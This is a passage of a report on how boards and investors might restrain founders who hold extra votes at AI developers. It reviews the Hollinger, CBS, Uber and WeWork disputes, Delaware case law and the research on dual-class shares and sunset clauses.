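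The board can still intervene, because Delaware law gives it authority over the chief executive whether or not a policy mentions that authority. In October 2026, the members of its safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. A majority of the directors could order Amodei to delay a release without dismissing him. But with the trust's fourth seat empty, that majority would need the vote of a director the trust did not choose.

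## Earlier attempts to restrain people with extra votes

No board at Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic has tried to remove a chief executive against the founders' votes, so the closest precedents come from other industries. Between 2003 and 2019, directors or investors at four American companies challenged someone with extra votes. Three of those challenged were chief executives, and all three lost their jobs without being defeated in a shareholder vote.

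| Target | Voting power and economic stake | Conduct objected to | Step taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrad Black, Hollinger International, 2003–04 | 72.8% of the votes, about 15% of the company | Unauthorised payments and a secret deal to sell control | Rights plan and lawsuit | Lost both his posts, and a court blocked the sale |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | 16% of the votes, about 10% of the company | Harassment and legal scandals at the company | Letter from investors with 40% of the votes | Resigned, but stayed on the board |
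| Shari Redstone, CBS, 2018 | 79.6% of the votes, 10.3% of the company | Pressure for a merger with Viacom | Special dividend of voting shares | Kept control, and the merger went ahead in 2019 |
| Adam Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | A majority of the votes, at 20 votes a share | Self-dealing and erratic behaviour | Investors balked at the share sale | Resigned and accepted three votes a share |

### Hollinger: a court sides with the directors

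Hollinger International owned the *Chicago Sun-Times*, London's *Daily Telegraph* and *The Jerusalem Post*. Conrad Black, its chair and chief executive, controlled it through a chain of companies. He owned about 65% of a private firm, which owned 78% of a Canadian holding company, which owned 30.3% of Hollinger International. His economic stake was therefore about 15%. But many of the holding company's shares in Hollinger International carried ten votes each, so it held 72.8% of the votes, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005).

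In May 2003 the investment firm Tweedy Browne, a large shareholder, asked Hollinger's board to investigate more than $70 million in payments to Black and other executives. The money was supposedly for promises not to compete with newspapers Hollinger had sold. A committee of three new directors found no proper authorisation for $15.6 million paid to Black and three colleagues, or for $16.55 million paid to the holding company. In return for some of the money, the executives had promised not to compete with one of Hollinger's own subsidiaries.

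Black had chosen most of the outside directors, and he could have removed the board by signing a written consent. Instead, in November 2003, he agreed to resign as chief executive, repay the money and, as chair, lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders equally. Leo Strine, the Delaware Court of Chancery judge in *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), concluded that Black feared the SEC and perhaps a criminal investigation. Some directors had reason to worry too, because Tweedy Browne had also accused the outside directors who allowed the payments.

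Black broke the agreement almost immediately. He secretly negotiated to sell the Canadian holding company, and with it control of Hollinger, to the brothers David and Frederick Barclay, who wanted the *Telegraph*. The directors removed him as chair in January 2004. He then used his votes to rewrite the bylaws, requiring the directors to agree unanimously on every important decision and abolishing a committee they had just formed to resist him. The committee adopted a shareholder rights plan anyway.

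A rights plan, also called a poison pill, deters anyone from buying a large stake without the board's approval. If a buyer's holding passes a set level, all the other shareholders can buy new shares cheaply. The buyer then owns a much smaller fraction of the company than it paid for. Hollinger's plan, which set the level at about 20%, made the Barclays' deal uneconomic unless they reached an agreement with the board.

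Strine blocked the sale in February 2004. He upheld the plan because Black had seriously breached his duties and the directors needed it only until they finished looking for a buyer. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* explains that the new bylaws complied with Delaware's corporation statute, but Strine struck them down because Black had adopted them in bad faith. The state's Supreme Court affirmed his rulings in 2005, along with judgments of nearly $30 million, most of it against Black and the holding company jointly. But it limited its approval of the plan to the "specific, rather extreme, circumstances of this case".

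A rights plan would do little against a founder who runs a company recklessly and has no wish to sell, because it would penalize whoever acquires a large stake without affecting the founder's existing votes. The ruling on the bylaws is a more useful precedent, because it means a court can cancel a lawful use of a founder's votes if that use furthers serious wrongdoing.

Even then, Strine left Black's holding company free to elect a new board. The SEC had made this less attractive by obtaining a court order that provided for a special monitor to protect the investigation.

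### CBS: a court lets the controlling shareholder move first

The directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to reduce a controlling shareholder's votes directly. The Redstone family's company, National Amusements, had 79.6% of the votes but only 10.3% of the economic stake, because most CBS shares carried no votes. Shari Redstone, who ran National Amusements and was vice chair of CBS, wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, a weaker media company that her family also controlled. A committee of independent CBS directors rejected the merger on 13 May 2018 but feared that she would replace the board to force it through.

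The committee proposed a special dividend of voting shares. Every CBS share, voting or non-voting, would receive the same fraction of a new voting share. Shareholders would keep the same economic stakes, but their voting power would move much closer to those stakes. National Amusements would fall from about 80% of the votes to 17%. The dividend would take effect only if the courts approved it.

Redstone could prevent this by dismissing the directors before they voted. On 14 May CBS sued and asked for a temporary order stopping her from changing the board or the bylaws. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed the bylaws. A dividend now needed the support of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. Three of the 14 directors represented National Amusements, so the other 11 made up only about 79% of the board.

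Judge Andre Bouchard refused the order on 17 May in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018). He agreed that CBS had a plausible claim against Redstone, because the company had promised investors for years that independent directors would govern it. But he thought the court could repair any harm later by cancelling the bylaw, reversing an improper removal of directors or remedying an unfair merger. He also relied on an earlier case that let a controlling shareholder act first to protect its control. He did not decide whether the dividend was lawful.

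CBS (2018) announced the same day that the directors unconnected with National Amusements had unanimously declared the dividend anyway, subject to the courts' approval.

A board trying to stop a dangerous AI release might have a stronger case for a temporary order, because courts can unwind a merger or award damages for it, but nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bouchard also wrote that a judge must weigh possible harm to the public before ruling on a request for such an order. The directors would still have to explain why the founder had no right to act first, and Bouchard knew of no court that had granted what CBS wanted.

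The two sides settled in September 2018, before any ruling on the dividend. Leslie Moonves, CBS's chief executive and an opponent of the merger, left at the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *With Leslie Moonves out Shari Redstone emerges winner in fight over control* (2018) reported that twelve women had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Six other directors left with him, including several of his allies. In a case like this, directors who resist a controlling shareholder may be protecting a chief executive who deserves scrutiny himself.

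Redstone helped pick the six new directors. National Amusements gave up one of its three board seats and promised not to propose a merger for two years, but Axios' *CBS readies for a new era without Les Moonves* (2018) pointed out that the boards of CBS and Viacom could still start one themselves. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019.

CBS shareholders sued, alleging that Redstone had begun promoting the merger again four months after the settlement. The Delaware Court of Chancery let most of their claims proceed (*In re CBS Corporation Stockholder Class Action and Derivative Litigation*, 2021). The defendants settled in 2023 for $167.5 million, which went to the merged company, which Redstone still controlled. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the directors' insurance could cover the cost. *Paramount Global Settles CBS* (Mishra, 2023) reports that the company also agreed to pay $122.5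 million to Viacom's former shareholders, who complained that the same merger had been unfair to them.

### Uber: investors with extra votes of their own

Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, was in a weaker position. He had about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes, according to a summary from Stanford Law School. On 20 June 2017 two venture capitalists handed him a letter from five investment firms, including Benchmark and Fidelity. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter in full.

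The investors objected to discrimination, harassment and retaliation at Uber, and to senior executives' reported behaviour after a rape in India. They also cited a lawsuit over trade secrets from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and an investigation into Greyball, software that Uber used to evade officials. They told Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently, and to give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors. He resigned within a day.

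The five firms owned 28% of the stock but had 40% of the votes, so unequal voting rights strengthened the people trying to restrain the chief executive. They still lacked a majority, and SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that they needed support from Garrett Camp, Uber's other founder, or Ryan Graves, an early employee, to force Kalanick out. The letter contained no threat to withhold money. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and Kalanick could hardly expect to raise more money if its main backers publicly demanded his removal.

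Kalanick kept his place on Uber's board. In August 2017 Benchmark sued to remove him, alleging that he had deceived it into letting him fill three board seats (Fortune, 2017). He called the suit a "public and personal attack", according to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor’s Lawsuit Against Him a ‘Public and Personal’* (2017). In January 2018 the Japanese investment company SoftBank helped end the dispute by buying a large stake in Uber. That month Uber also moved to one vote per share, and Benchmark dropped the suit.

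### WeWork: a founder who needed the share sale

Adam Neumann, co-founder and chief executive of the office-rental company WeWork, had a majority of the votes. WeWork planned to list in 2019 with 20 votes for each of his shares, according to Fortune's *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann* (2019). Its prospectus revealed huge losses and large loans to executives. The Real Deal's *Adam Neumann expected to step down as WeWork's CEO* (2019) reported that Neumann alone had taken almost $1 billion in loans and credit lines from WeWork and its lenders. WeWork had also agreed to pay a company he partly owned $5.9 million for the trademark "We", but then reversed the deal.

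Investors lost interest, and both lead banks had doubts about going ahead. WeWork first cut Neumann's shares from 20 votes each to ten. On 24 September he agreed to resign as chief executive and accept three votes a share, though he stayed on as non-executive chair. If nobody else had super-voting shares, a founder would need 4.8% of the company for a majority of votes at 20 votes a share, and 25% at three.

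SoftBank, WeWork's largest outside investor, and other shareholders had turned against Neumann as estimates of the company's value plunged, according to The National's *WeWork CEO steps down and cedes control after investor revolt*. He could have outvoted them, but WeWork was running out of cash, and a $6 billion bank loan depended on the listing. WeWork was still short of cash after he stepped down as chief executive. Its bonds at first fell to their lowest price in more than four months, Fortune (2019) reported. SoftBank rescued the company in October, and Neumann left the board.

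### What differs at a listed company

Uber and WeWork were both private, so a few investors owned large stakes and could negotiate with the founder in person. At a listed company, thousands of funds and individuals usually own the shares, and five of them would rarely have 40% of the votes. Investors who act together must also disclose that they are doing so once they jointly hold more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Investors in a private company usually find it hard to sell, which gives them more reason to press for a change of chief executive than shareholders in a listed company, who can sell whenever the market is open.

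On the other hand, a listed company has to publish its accounts and its dealings with executives, and the SEC can punish false statements. Tweedy Browne published its demands to Hollinger in an SEC filing, which drew unwelcome attention to Black. A fall in the share price also shows publicly that investors are unhappy, whereas a private company may go months without revaluing its shares. WeWork was private when Neumann was forced out, but it had already been required to publish a prospectus.

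### Why Redstone held out and the others did not

Black and Neumann each had enough votes to keep their jobs, but Black feared investigators and Neumann's company needed money, and votes could solve neither problem. The court became important only later, when it held Black to the promises he had made out of fear. Redstone had neither problem in 2018, because CBS was thriving and she was not under investigation. The judge also thought any harm she did could be repaired afterwards. Unlike the other three, Kalanick lacked a majority and might have lost a vote.

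In all four disputes, investors and directors objected mainly to self-dealing, an unattractive merger or damage to the business, rather than to danger to the public. The Uber dispute came closest to being about public danger, since the company's scandals involved harm to employees and passengers, but the investors also warned that the company's value was at risk.

### AI developers' need for capital

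Developing advanced AI costs far more than renting out offices, but that does not necessarily give investors an even stronger hold on the people who run AI companies. A private developer that needs new money every year has to satisfy investors each time, and they can demand a new chief executive, board seats or an end to extra votes in return. The demand is credible only if the company cannot easily get the money elsewhere.

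By September 2019 hardly anyone except SoftBank would finance WeWork, whereas OpenAI still had other willing investors when some shareholders doubted Altman in 2026.

Investors can also use their influence to protect a chief executive, as OpenAI's backers did for Altman in 2023. Some of the largest investors in AI developers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also sell them computing power. These companies could hurt a developer more than an ordinary shareholder could by withdrawing their support, but they may be reluctant to slow it down because they earn more when it grows quickly.

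Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their AI work with profits from their other businesses. Their investors have never had the leverage that SoftBank had over WeWork.

A successful listing weakens investors' hold over a company in several ways. The company raises a large amount of cash at once. After that, most people who buy shares pay the previous owner, not the company, so a shareholder who sells in protest takes no money out of it. If the company needs more cash, it can sell shares to many buyers, none of whom is important enough to dictate terms. Private investors also usually lose their contractual vetoes and guaranteed board seats when a company lists.

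A founder is therefore most exposed to pressure from investors just before the listing, when the company has published its prospectus but hasn't yet raised the money. The pension funds that objected to Musk's control of SpaceX did so at this point, but they failed because SpaceX, unlike WeWork, had plenty of other buyers for its shares.

Investors can regain bargaining power if a listed developer spends cash faster than it earns it, as SpaceX was doing in mid-2026. New investors could then ask for concessions, but only if they cared more about the chief executive's conduct than about buying shares at a low price.

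### The law on controlling shareholders' votes

Since the CBS dispute, Delaware's courts have said more about when a controlling shareholder may use votes against a board. The main case involved Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores. He removed two directors and changed the bylaws to prevent a liquidation that he thought would harm the company. He later bought out the other shareholders, who sued.

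In January 2024, in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the judge, Travis Laster, distinguished between controlling shareholders blocking a change and imposing one. They may refuse to sell their shares, vote against a deal or not vote at all without breaching any duty to other shareholders (Jones Day, *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties*, 2024). But if they use their votes to change the status quo, they must not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence (Mercer and Zhou, 2024). They must also show that they acted in good faith for a legitimate purpose, reasonably believed the action was necessary, and chose a reasonable way to do it.

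Lampert passed this test for removing the directors and changing the bylaws. He lost on the buyout because the price and the process were unfair, and the court awarded the other shareholders more than $18 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Stockholder Conduct Did Not Breach Fiduciary Duties* (2024). Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide whether the same test applies when a controlling shareholder acts on a "clear day", with no dispute under way.

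This distinction affects Meta and SpaceX differently. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg and he replaced them to get his job back, he would be changing the status quo and might have to justify doing so in court. He could argue, as Lampert did, that the directors were damaging the company. A judge would ask whether he reasonably believed that, not whether the public would be safer without him. Musk can keep his job at SpaceX by refusing to consent to his dismissal, which *Sears Hometown* would allow. SpaceX is in any case a Texas company, and Texas law further limits shareholders' suits.

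In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, a law that gives controlling shareholders more protection. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended it for the state, says legislators acted amid concern that companies might move elsewhere. Under the law, courts cannot block a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder, or award damages for it, if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it. A buyout that takes the company private needs both approvals to get this protection.

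Before SB 21, Redstone would have needed both approvals for the court to treat the CBS merger leniently early in the lawsuit. She refused to give the other shareholders a vote, which helped the suit survive. Today a committee's approval might be enough, although shareholders could still argue that its members were not disinterested.

SB 21 also restricts shareholders' demands for internal records, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) notes. The CBS shareholders had sued for such records before they challenged the merger. Those records included an email in which Redstone sought board candidates whose loyalty she could trust. Shareholders would now find it harder to get such an email, because the law mostly limits them to formal documents such as board minutes.

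A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 after the company agreed to a $117 million asset purchase involving its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law unconstitutionally reduced the court's powers and cancelled claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The law also covers deals made before it passed, unless a lawsuit over them was pending or complete by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*.

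These protections mainly address self-dealing, so they would rarely matter if a founder released a dangerous model. Shareholders would have to rely on the directors' duty of oversight, or on the *Sears Hometown* test if the founder used votes to overrule the board. Directors who expect such a fight would benefit from getting the founder's promises in writing beforehand. Strine relied heavily on the agreement Black had signed, whereas CBS's directors had only the company's general statements about an independent board.

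## What research finds about unequal voting rights

Four disputes are too few to show whether extra votes usually protect a chief executive. Economists and lawyers have studied hundreds of dual-class companies, mainly to learn whether unequal voting costs investors money. A few have also compared how often dual-class and single-class companies replace their chief executives, and the newest studies find little difference. But many executives of dual-class companies have far fewer votes than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

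### Why founders want control

In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) argue that investors are normally protected either by their power to replace the chief executive or by a controlling owner's large share of any loss. Shareholders can replace a chief executive who owns few shares and so loses little when the company does badly. They cannot remove a majority owner, but that owner bears more than half of any loss. When a founder has 5% of the shares and most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot remove the founder, who bears only 5% of any loss.

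Suppose a founder owns 5% of a $10 billion company but controls most of its votes, and a new chief executive would raise the company's value by $1 billion. By stepping down, the founder would gain $50 million and the other shareholders would gain $950 million. If the founder values the job's pay, prestige and power at $60 million, the founder is better off staying, and the other shareholders can't outvote that decision. A founder who owned half of the company would give up $500 million by staying.

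More generally, a founder with an economic stake *s* gains from taking a private benefit worth *B* whenever it costs the company less than *B*/*s*. The table applies this to a private benefit of $50 million.

| Founder's economic stake | Largest loss to the company that the founder would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million |
| 25% | $200 million |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion |

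Because the acceptable loss grows quickly as the stake shrinks, Bebchuk and Kastiel worry most about founders who can sell nearly all their shares without losing control. They found that more than 80% of dual-class companies had rules letting the controller keep control with less than 10% of the company, and more than 30% had rules allowing it with less than 5%. The two founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, had about 18% each after it listed in 2017, but could have kept control with 1.4% each.

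On this theory, owning 46% of SpaceX should restrain Musk more than owning 13.5% of Meta restrains Zuckerberg, although SpaceX's charter would let Musk sell down to about 3%. The theory may exaggerate the problem at very large companies. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the founder $500 million, and few private benefits are worth that much.

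Goshen and Hamdani (2013) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders seek control for the freedom to pursue a vision, rather than mainly to enrich themselves. By a vision they mean any strategy that the founder believes will earn more than the market's usual return. Without that control, investors who cannot yet judge the plan might stop it halfway. If the plan succeeds, all shareholders benefit in proportion to their stakes. Goshen and Hamdani therefore want the law to protect both the other shareholders and the founder's freedom to carry out the plan.

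The two theories are hard to tell apart while the founder is still spending the money. Zuckerberg may have kept funding the metaverse because he believed in it, or because he enjoyed building it and other shareholders bore more than 80% of the cost. A founder can also sincerely believe in a bad plan, and extra votes protect that plan as much as they would a good one.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a less intuitive argument, developed partly by Ferreira, that unequal votes can make a founder easier to replace. In a single-class company, a challenger may have to buy a large block of the founder's shares to take control. The founder knows more than the challenger about what the shares are worth and may hold out for a high price. With two classes, the founder can hand over control and keep most of the economic stake. But this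 helps only if the founder is willing to make way for someone better, so it is unlikely to help replace one who is determined to stay.

### Listings and returns through 2025

Unequal voting has become more common among newly listed American companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 961 dual-class companies among the 9,343 that listed between 1980 and 2025, or about 10%. In 2025 alone, 37 of 90 were dual-class, or 41%. The change is sharpest in technology, where 3 of 53 newly listed companies had unequal votes in 2014, compared with 15 of 31 in 2025.

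Adams and Ferreira put the 2025 figure at about 35%, partly because they leave out companies with a partnership structure often used for tax purposes. They also show that the largest companies are the most likely to have unequal votes. By market value, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of 2025 technology listings.

Ritter also calculated how the shares performed over the three years after their first day of trading, or until the end of 2025 for recent listings. He compared them with the whole market and with companies of similar size and valuation.

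| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

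Investors in dual-class technology companies did well on average, though a few very successful companies can greatly raise an average. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies performed almost equally relative to similar companies.

Investors who distrust a founder pay less for the shares at the start, so they can earn a good return even if the founder wastes some of the company's money. High returns therefore do not prove that founder control makes companies better. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that investors in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in single-class companies without family control. They interpreted the difference as compensation for the risk that the family would exploit other shareholders. Adams and Ferreira reply that founders' skill could also explain it.

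### Company value, pay and acquisitions

Researchers who study value directly usually use Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) built the first comprehensive record of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held, on average, about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic stake. According to Adams and Ferreira, *q* was generally lower where the gap between votes and stake was wider. Among dual-class companies alone, *q* was higher where insiders had a larger economic stake and lower where they had more votes.

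Gompers and his co-authors then tested whether the votes caused the lower value. They looked for features that would make a company more likely to have two classes of shares without otherwise affecting its value, such as being named after a person. But a family name may also indicate that a founding family is still involved, which can itself affect value. In these tests, the link between value and insiders' votes almost disappeared, while the link between value and insiders' economic stakes mostly remained. The study is therefore better evidence that too little insider ownership hurts investors than that too much insider voting power does.

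Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied how investors might lose money at dual-class companies. Their largest sample contained 503 such companies between 1995 and 2003, where insiders held an average of 67% of the votes and 39% of the economic stake. Where the ratio of insiders' votes to their stake was higher, chief executives were paid more and investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held. Large capital investments also added less value at these companies, share prices reacted worse to acquisition announcements, and managers were less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked.

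All four patterns were stronger where insiders had more than half of the votes, as the theory of private benefits predicts. The result on acquisitions is the most relevant to restraining an executive, because it suggests that secure managers pay less attention to investors' objections. However, the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell shares, so the study cannot show which matters more. The study also did not test for cause, and expressed doubt that anyone could find a reliable way to do so.

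Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, studied 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, of which 253 had two classes of shares. The dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to their earnings for at least five years, but their later returns were not unusually poor. Investors seem to have allowed for the risk when they bought, so founders paid for their control by selling shares at a lower price. In the 37 companies that moved to one vote per share within five years, shareholders earned 5% to 6% more than expected around the change.

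### Why a company's age matters

The newer studies find that companies with unequal voting rights are valued more highly than single-class companies at first and less highly later. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted about six years and then turned into a discount.

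Only companies run by founders younger than 49 started with a premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and economic stake had widened, usually because insiders sold shares. Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% in eight years. These findings support both theories, since young founders' plans seem to be worth protecting at first, and the cost of private benefits rises as founders sell.

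Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, explain the pattern with a model. A founder who expects shareholders to dismiss him once the hardest work is done has less reason to do that work. Extra votes remove this fear, so he works harder. But the longer he stays, the more he takes for himself. After *t* years he takes a fraction

*φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*))

of the company's cash flow, where *φ* is the most he can ever take and *τ* sets how quickly he approaches it. If *φ* is 20% and *τ* is 0.1, he takes about 2% after one year and 13% after ten.

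The researchers tested the model on companies that changed their voting structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 switched to unequal votes and about 350 to a single class of shares. The researchers compared each one over time with companies that had not switched. After a change to unequal votes, *q* rose by 0.21, but the gain had almost disappeared ten years later. The number of patents, which they used as a sign of the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. After a change to a single class, *q* fell and later recovered, while patents stayed lower.

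Investors' reactions also depended on the company's age. When a company aged 12 or younger announced unequal votes, its shares rose 2.9% more than expected. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points worse, which implies that their shares did slightly worse than expected. The paper replaces Kim and Michaely's *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2018), which also found an early premium that faded with age.

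Meta has been listed for 14 years and Alphabet, counting from Google's listing, for 22. By those ages, the average company with unequal voting rights trades at a discount. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, so both would be in the early period. But SpaceX is 24 years old and its founder is in his fifties, so even though it listed recently, it is not much like the young companies that earned the premium.

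### Why causation is hard to establish

Founders choose their voting structure, so companies that adopt dual-class shares already differ from those that don't. If investors are eager to buy a company's shares, its founder can demand both a high price and extra votes. The early premium might therefore reflect how attractive these companies already were. Investors in SpaceX and Anthropic accepted terms that a weaker company might have had to drop, as WeWork did.

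There is good evidence that founders' bargaining power affects whether they get control. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019. According to Adams and Ferreira, the study found that founders were more likely to get control when private investors had plenty of money to offer as an alternative to listing. From 2006, cloud computing let software and internet companies rent computers instead of buying them, so they needed less capital from investors. Listings with founder control then became more common among those companies than among others.

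Kim and colleagues compare each company with its own past, which removes differences between companies that never change, such as industry. They also found that *q* and patents had moved similarly at switching and non-switching companies before the change, and that the effects were strongest in industries where a founder's work is hard to use elsewhere. They found a similar rise in value in a comparison based on differences between US stock exchanges' listing rules in the early 1980s. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of two groups. However, a founder might seek extra votes just before a promising invention that outsiders do not yet know about, and value and patents would then have risen anyway.

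A change imposed on founders is more informative than one they choose. Belgium's parliament abolished unequal voting in 1934. Dual-class companies had recently made up half of the Brussels market by value. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted unequal votes after they were founded, and fell slightly at those that had started with them. This fits the idea that unequal votes suit some companies early on and hurt others later. But Adams and Ferreira note that the study does not allow for many share prices moving together on the same day, so its results are less certain than they look.

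### Do dual-class companies dismiss fewer chief executives?

In an older study, Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives slightly less often than single-class companies did, and that replacement depended less on accounting results. The companies they studied went public in the 1990s, when dual-class companies were less likely than they are now to be technology businesses run by their founders.

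Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, studied companies more like today's AI developers. They matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with two single-class companies, and followed the chief executives until July 2025. The median time from listing to the chief executive's departure was 5.6 years at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class companies.

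Takeovers explained the difference. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones, and an acquisition usually ended the chief executive's tenure. Other departures, whether by resignation or board decision, were about equally common in the two groups, at 7% to 8% a year. Extra votes therefore seemed to protect executives from takeovers. That protection matters less at the largest AI companies, which few bidders could afford to buy.

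Aran and colleagues also estimated what share of departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. For example, if 3% of chief executives leave each year when their companies do very well, but 8% leave overall, the extra five points, or about 63% of all departures, are linked to weaker performance. Using a more elaborate version of this calculation, they attributed 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones to poor performance, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chief executive's own voting power made no clear difference either.

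The ride-hailing company Lyft is one example. Its two founders had about 48% of the votes after it listed in 2019, and the Council of Institutional Investors warned that other shareholders would be almost powerless. Four years later, one of the founders, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive and an outsider replaced him. But Green became chair of the board, and the founders did not have a majority of the votes, so his departure is weak evidence about a founder who does, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

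Extra votes may still make boards hesitate to replace a chief executive, judging by share prices. When dual-class companies announced a new chief executive, their shares rose on average, while shares in single-class companies barely moved or fell. Aran and colleagues suggest that dual-class companies replace a chief executive only when the change would bring large benefits. If so, some chief executives at these companies keep jobs they would have lost at single-class companies.

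Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with a much larger sample that included 466 dual-class companies. The chief executive in charge at listing could expect to serve 6.2 of the next ten years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one. Among founders the difference was about seven weeks, with a margin of error that ran from six months less at dual-class companies to nine months more. Extra votes therefore did not add several years to the average founder's time as chief executive in that decade.

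In a cruder comparison, founders with extra votes were slightly more likely to remain chief executive. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founders at dual-class companies were still in the job, compared with 67% at single-class ones. But this leaves out companies that failed or were acquired.

Being a founder mattered more than having extra votes. Founders served about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives over the decade. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that some executives have power over their boards because people think they are uniquely valuable, whatever their formal powers. Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026, with only 3.6% of the votes, fits this explanation. Aran and Pollman point out in *Ousted* that companies have pushed out many founders despite their control rights, but that some later return.

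These studies relate chief executives' departures to share prices or profits, and none measures how boards respond to misconduct. A chief executive who behaves dangerously while profits rise would count as a success. Dismissals are also hard to tell from resignations, because many executives leave before the board votes, as Travis Kalanick did at Uber.

There is also little evidence on chief executives who hold a majority of the votes. Field and Lowry (2022) studied US listings from 1988 to 2017 and found that in nearly 60% of dual-class companies the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. In many cases another company or a different shareholder held the power. Average results for dual-class companies are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a chief executive can replace the whole board. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11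 years after a dual-class listing. Zuckerberg has already lasted 14 years, and the averages cannot be used to predict what would happen if his directors tried to dismiss him.

### Sunset clauses

Sunset clauses differ mainly in what triggers the change to one vote per share.

| Trigger | Argument for it | How a founder can keep control |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as seven years after listing | The benefits of founder control fade with time | Win a vote to extend it, if the clause allows one |
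| The founder's economic stake falls below a set level | A founder with a small stake bears little of any loss | Keep enough shares |
| The founder dies, leaves or transfers the shares | The founder's talent was the reason for the extra votes | Stay in the job and keep the shares |

The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to adopt a seven-year limit on unequal voting, which is the council's general policy for dual-class companies. In 2018 the council petitioned the US stock exchanges to require time limits. The fund manager BlackRock has also said that unequal voting should last for a limited time. Institutional Shareholder Services generally opposes directors of dual-class companies unless the extra votes end within seven years.

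The study by Cremers and his co-authors is the best evidence for a limit of about that length, because the average company in it began to trade at a discount in the seventh year. Founders also rarely give up extra votes by choice. Only about 18% of the companies in the study moved to a single class of shares within nine years.

Sunset clauses are common, but most leave the timing largely to the founder. An earlier version of the research by Kim and colleagues found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had one, usually triggered by selling or transferring shares. The Council of Institutional Investors says a growing proportion of dual-class companies have time limits, though SpaceX does not. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were much less likely than other dual-class companies to set limits based on time or ownership.

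A minimum ownership requirement would address Bebchuk and Kastiel's main concern. A 10% minimum would not affect Musk or Zuckerberg now, but it would stop either of them from selling most of his shares and keeping control. A clause triggered by the founder's departure restrains a chief executive least. It prevents heirs and successors from inheriting the extra votes, but it also gives the founder another reason to stay.

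Kim and colleagues object that a time limit could weaken the founder's effort from the beginning, because the founder would expect to lose the job and its private benefits later. They compared companies that moved to a single class with and without a sunset clause. The change lowered *q* at companies without a clause but had no clear effect at companies with one. They took this as a sign that founders with a clause had made less effort from the start, so there was less to lose. A simpler explanation is that investors already knew the unequal voting rights would end and had priced the shares accordingly.

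If exchanges required a time limit, some founders might also stay private for longer or sell fewer shares to the public. Some legal scholars think companies should be free to offer any terms that investors will accept. That argument is more persuasive if investors understand the terms, but Bebchuk and Kastiel found that companies seldom disclose how few shares a founder needs to keep control.

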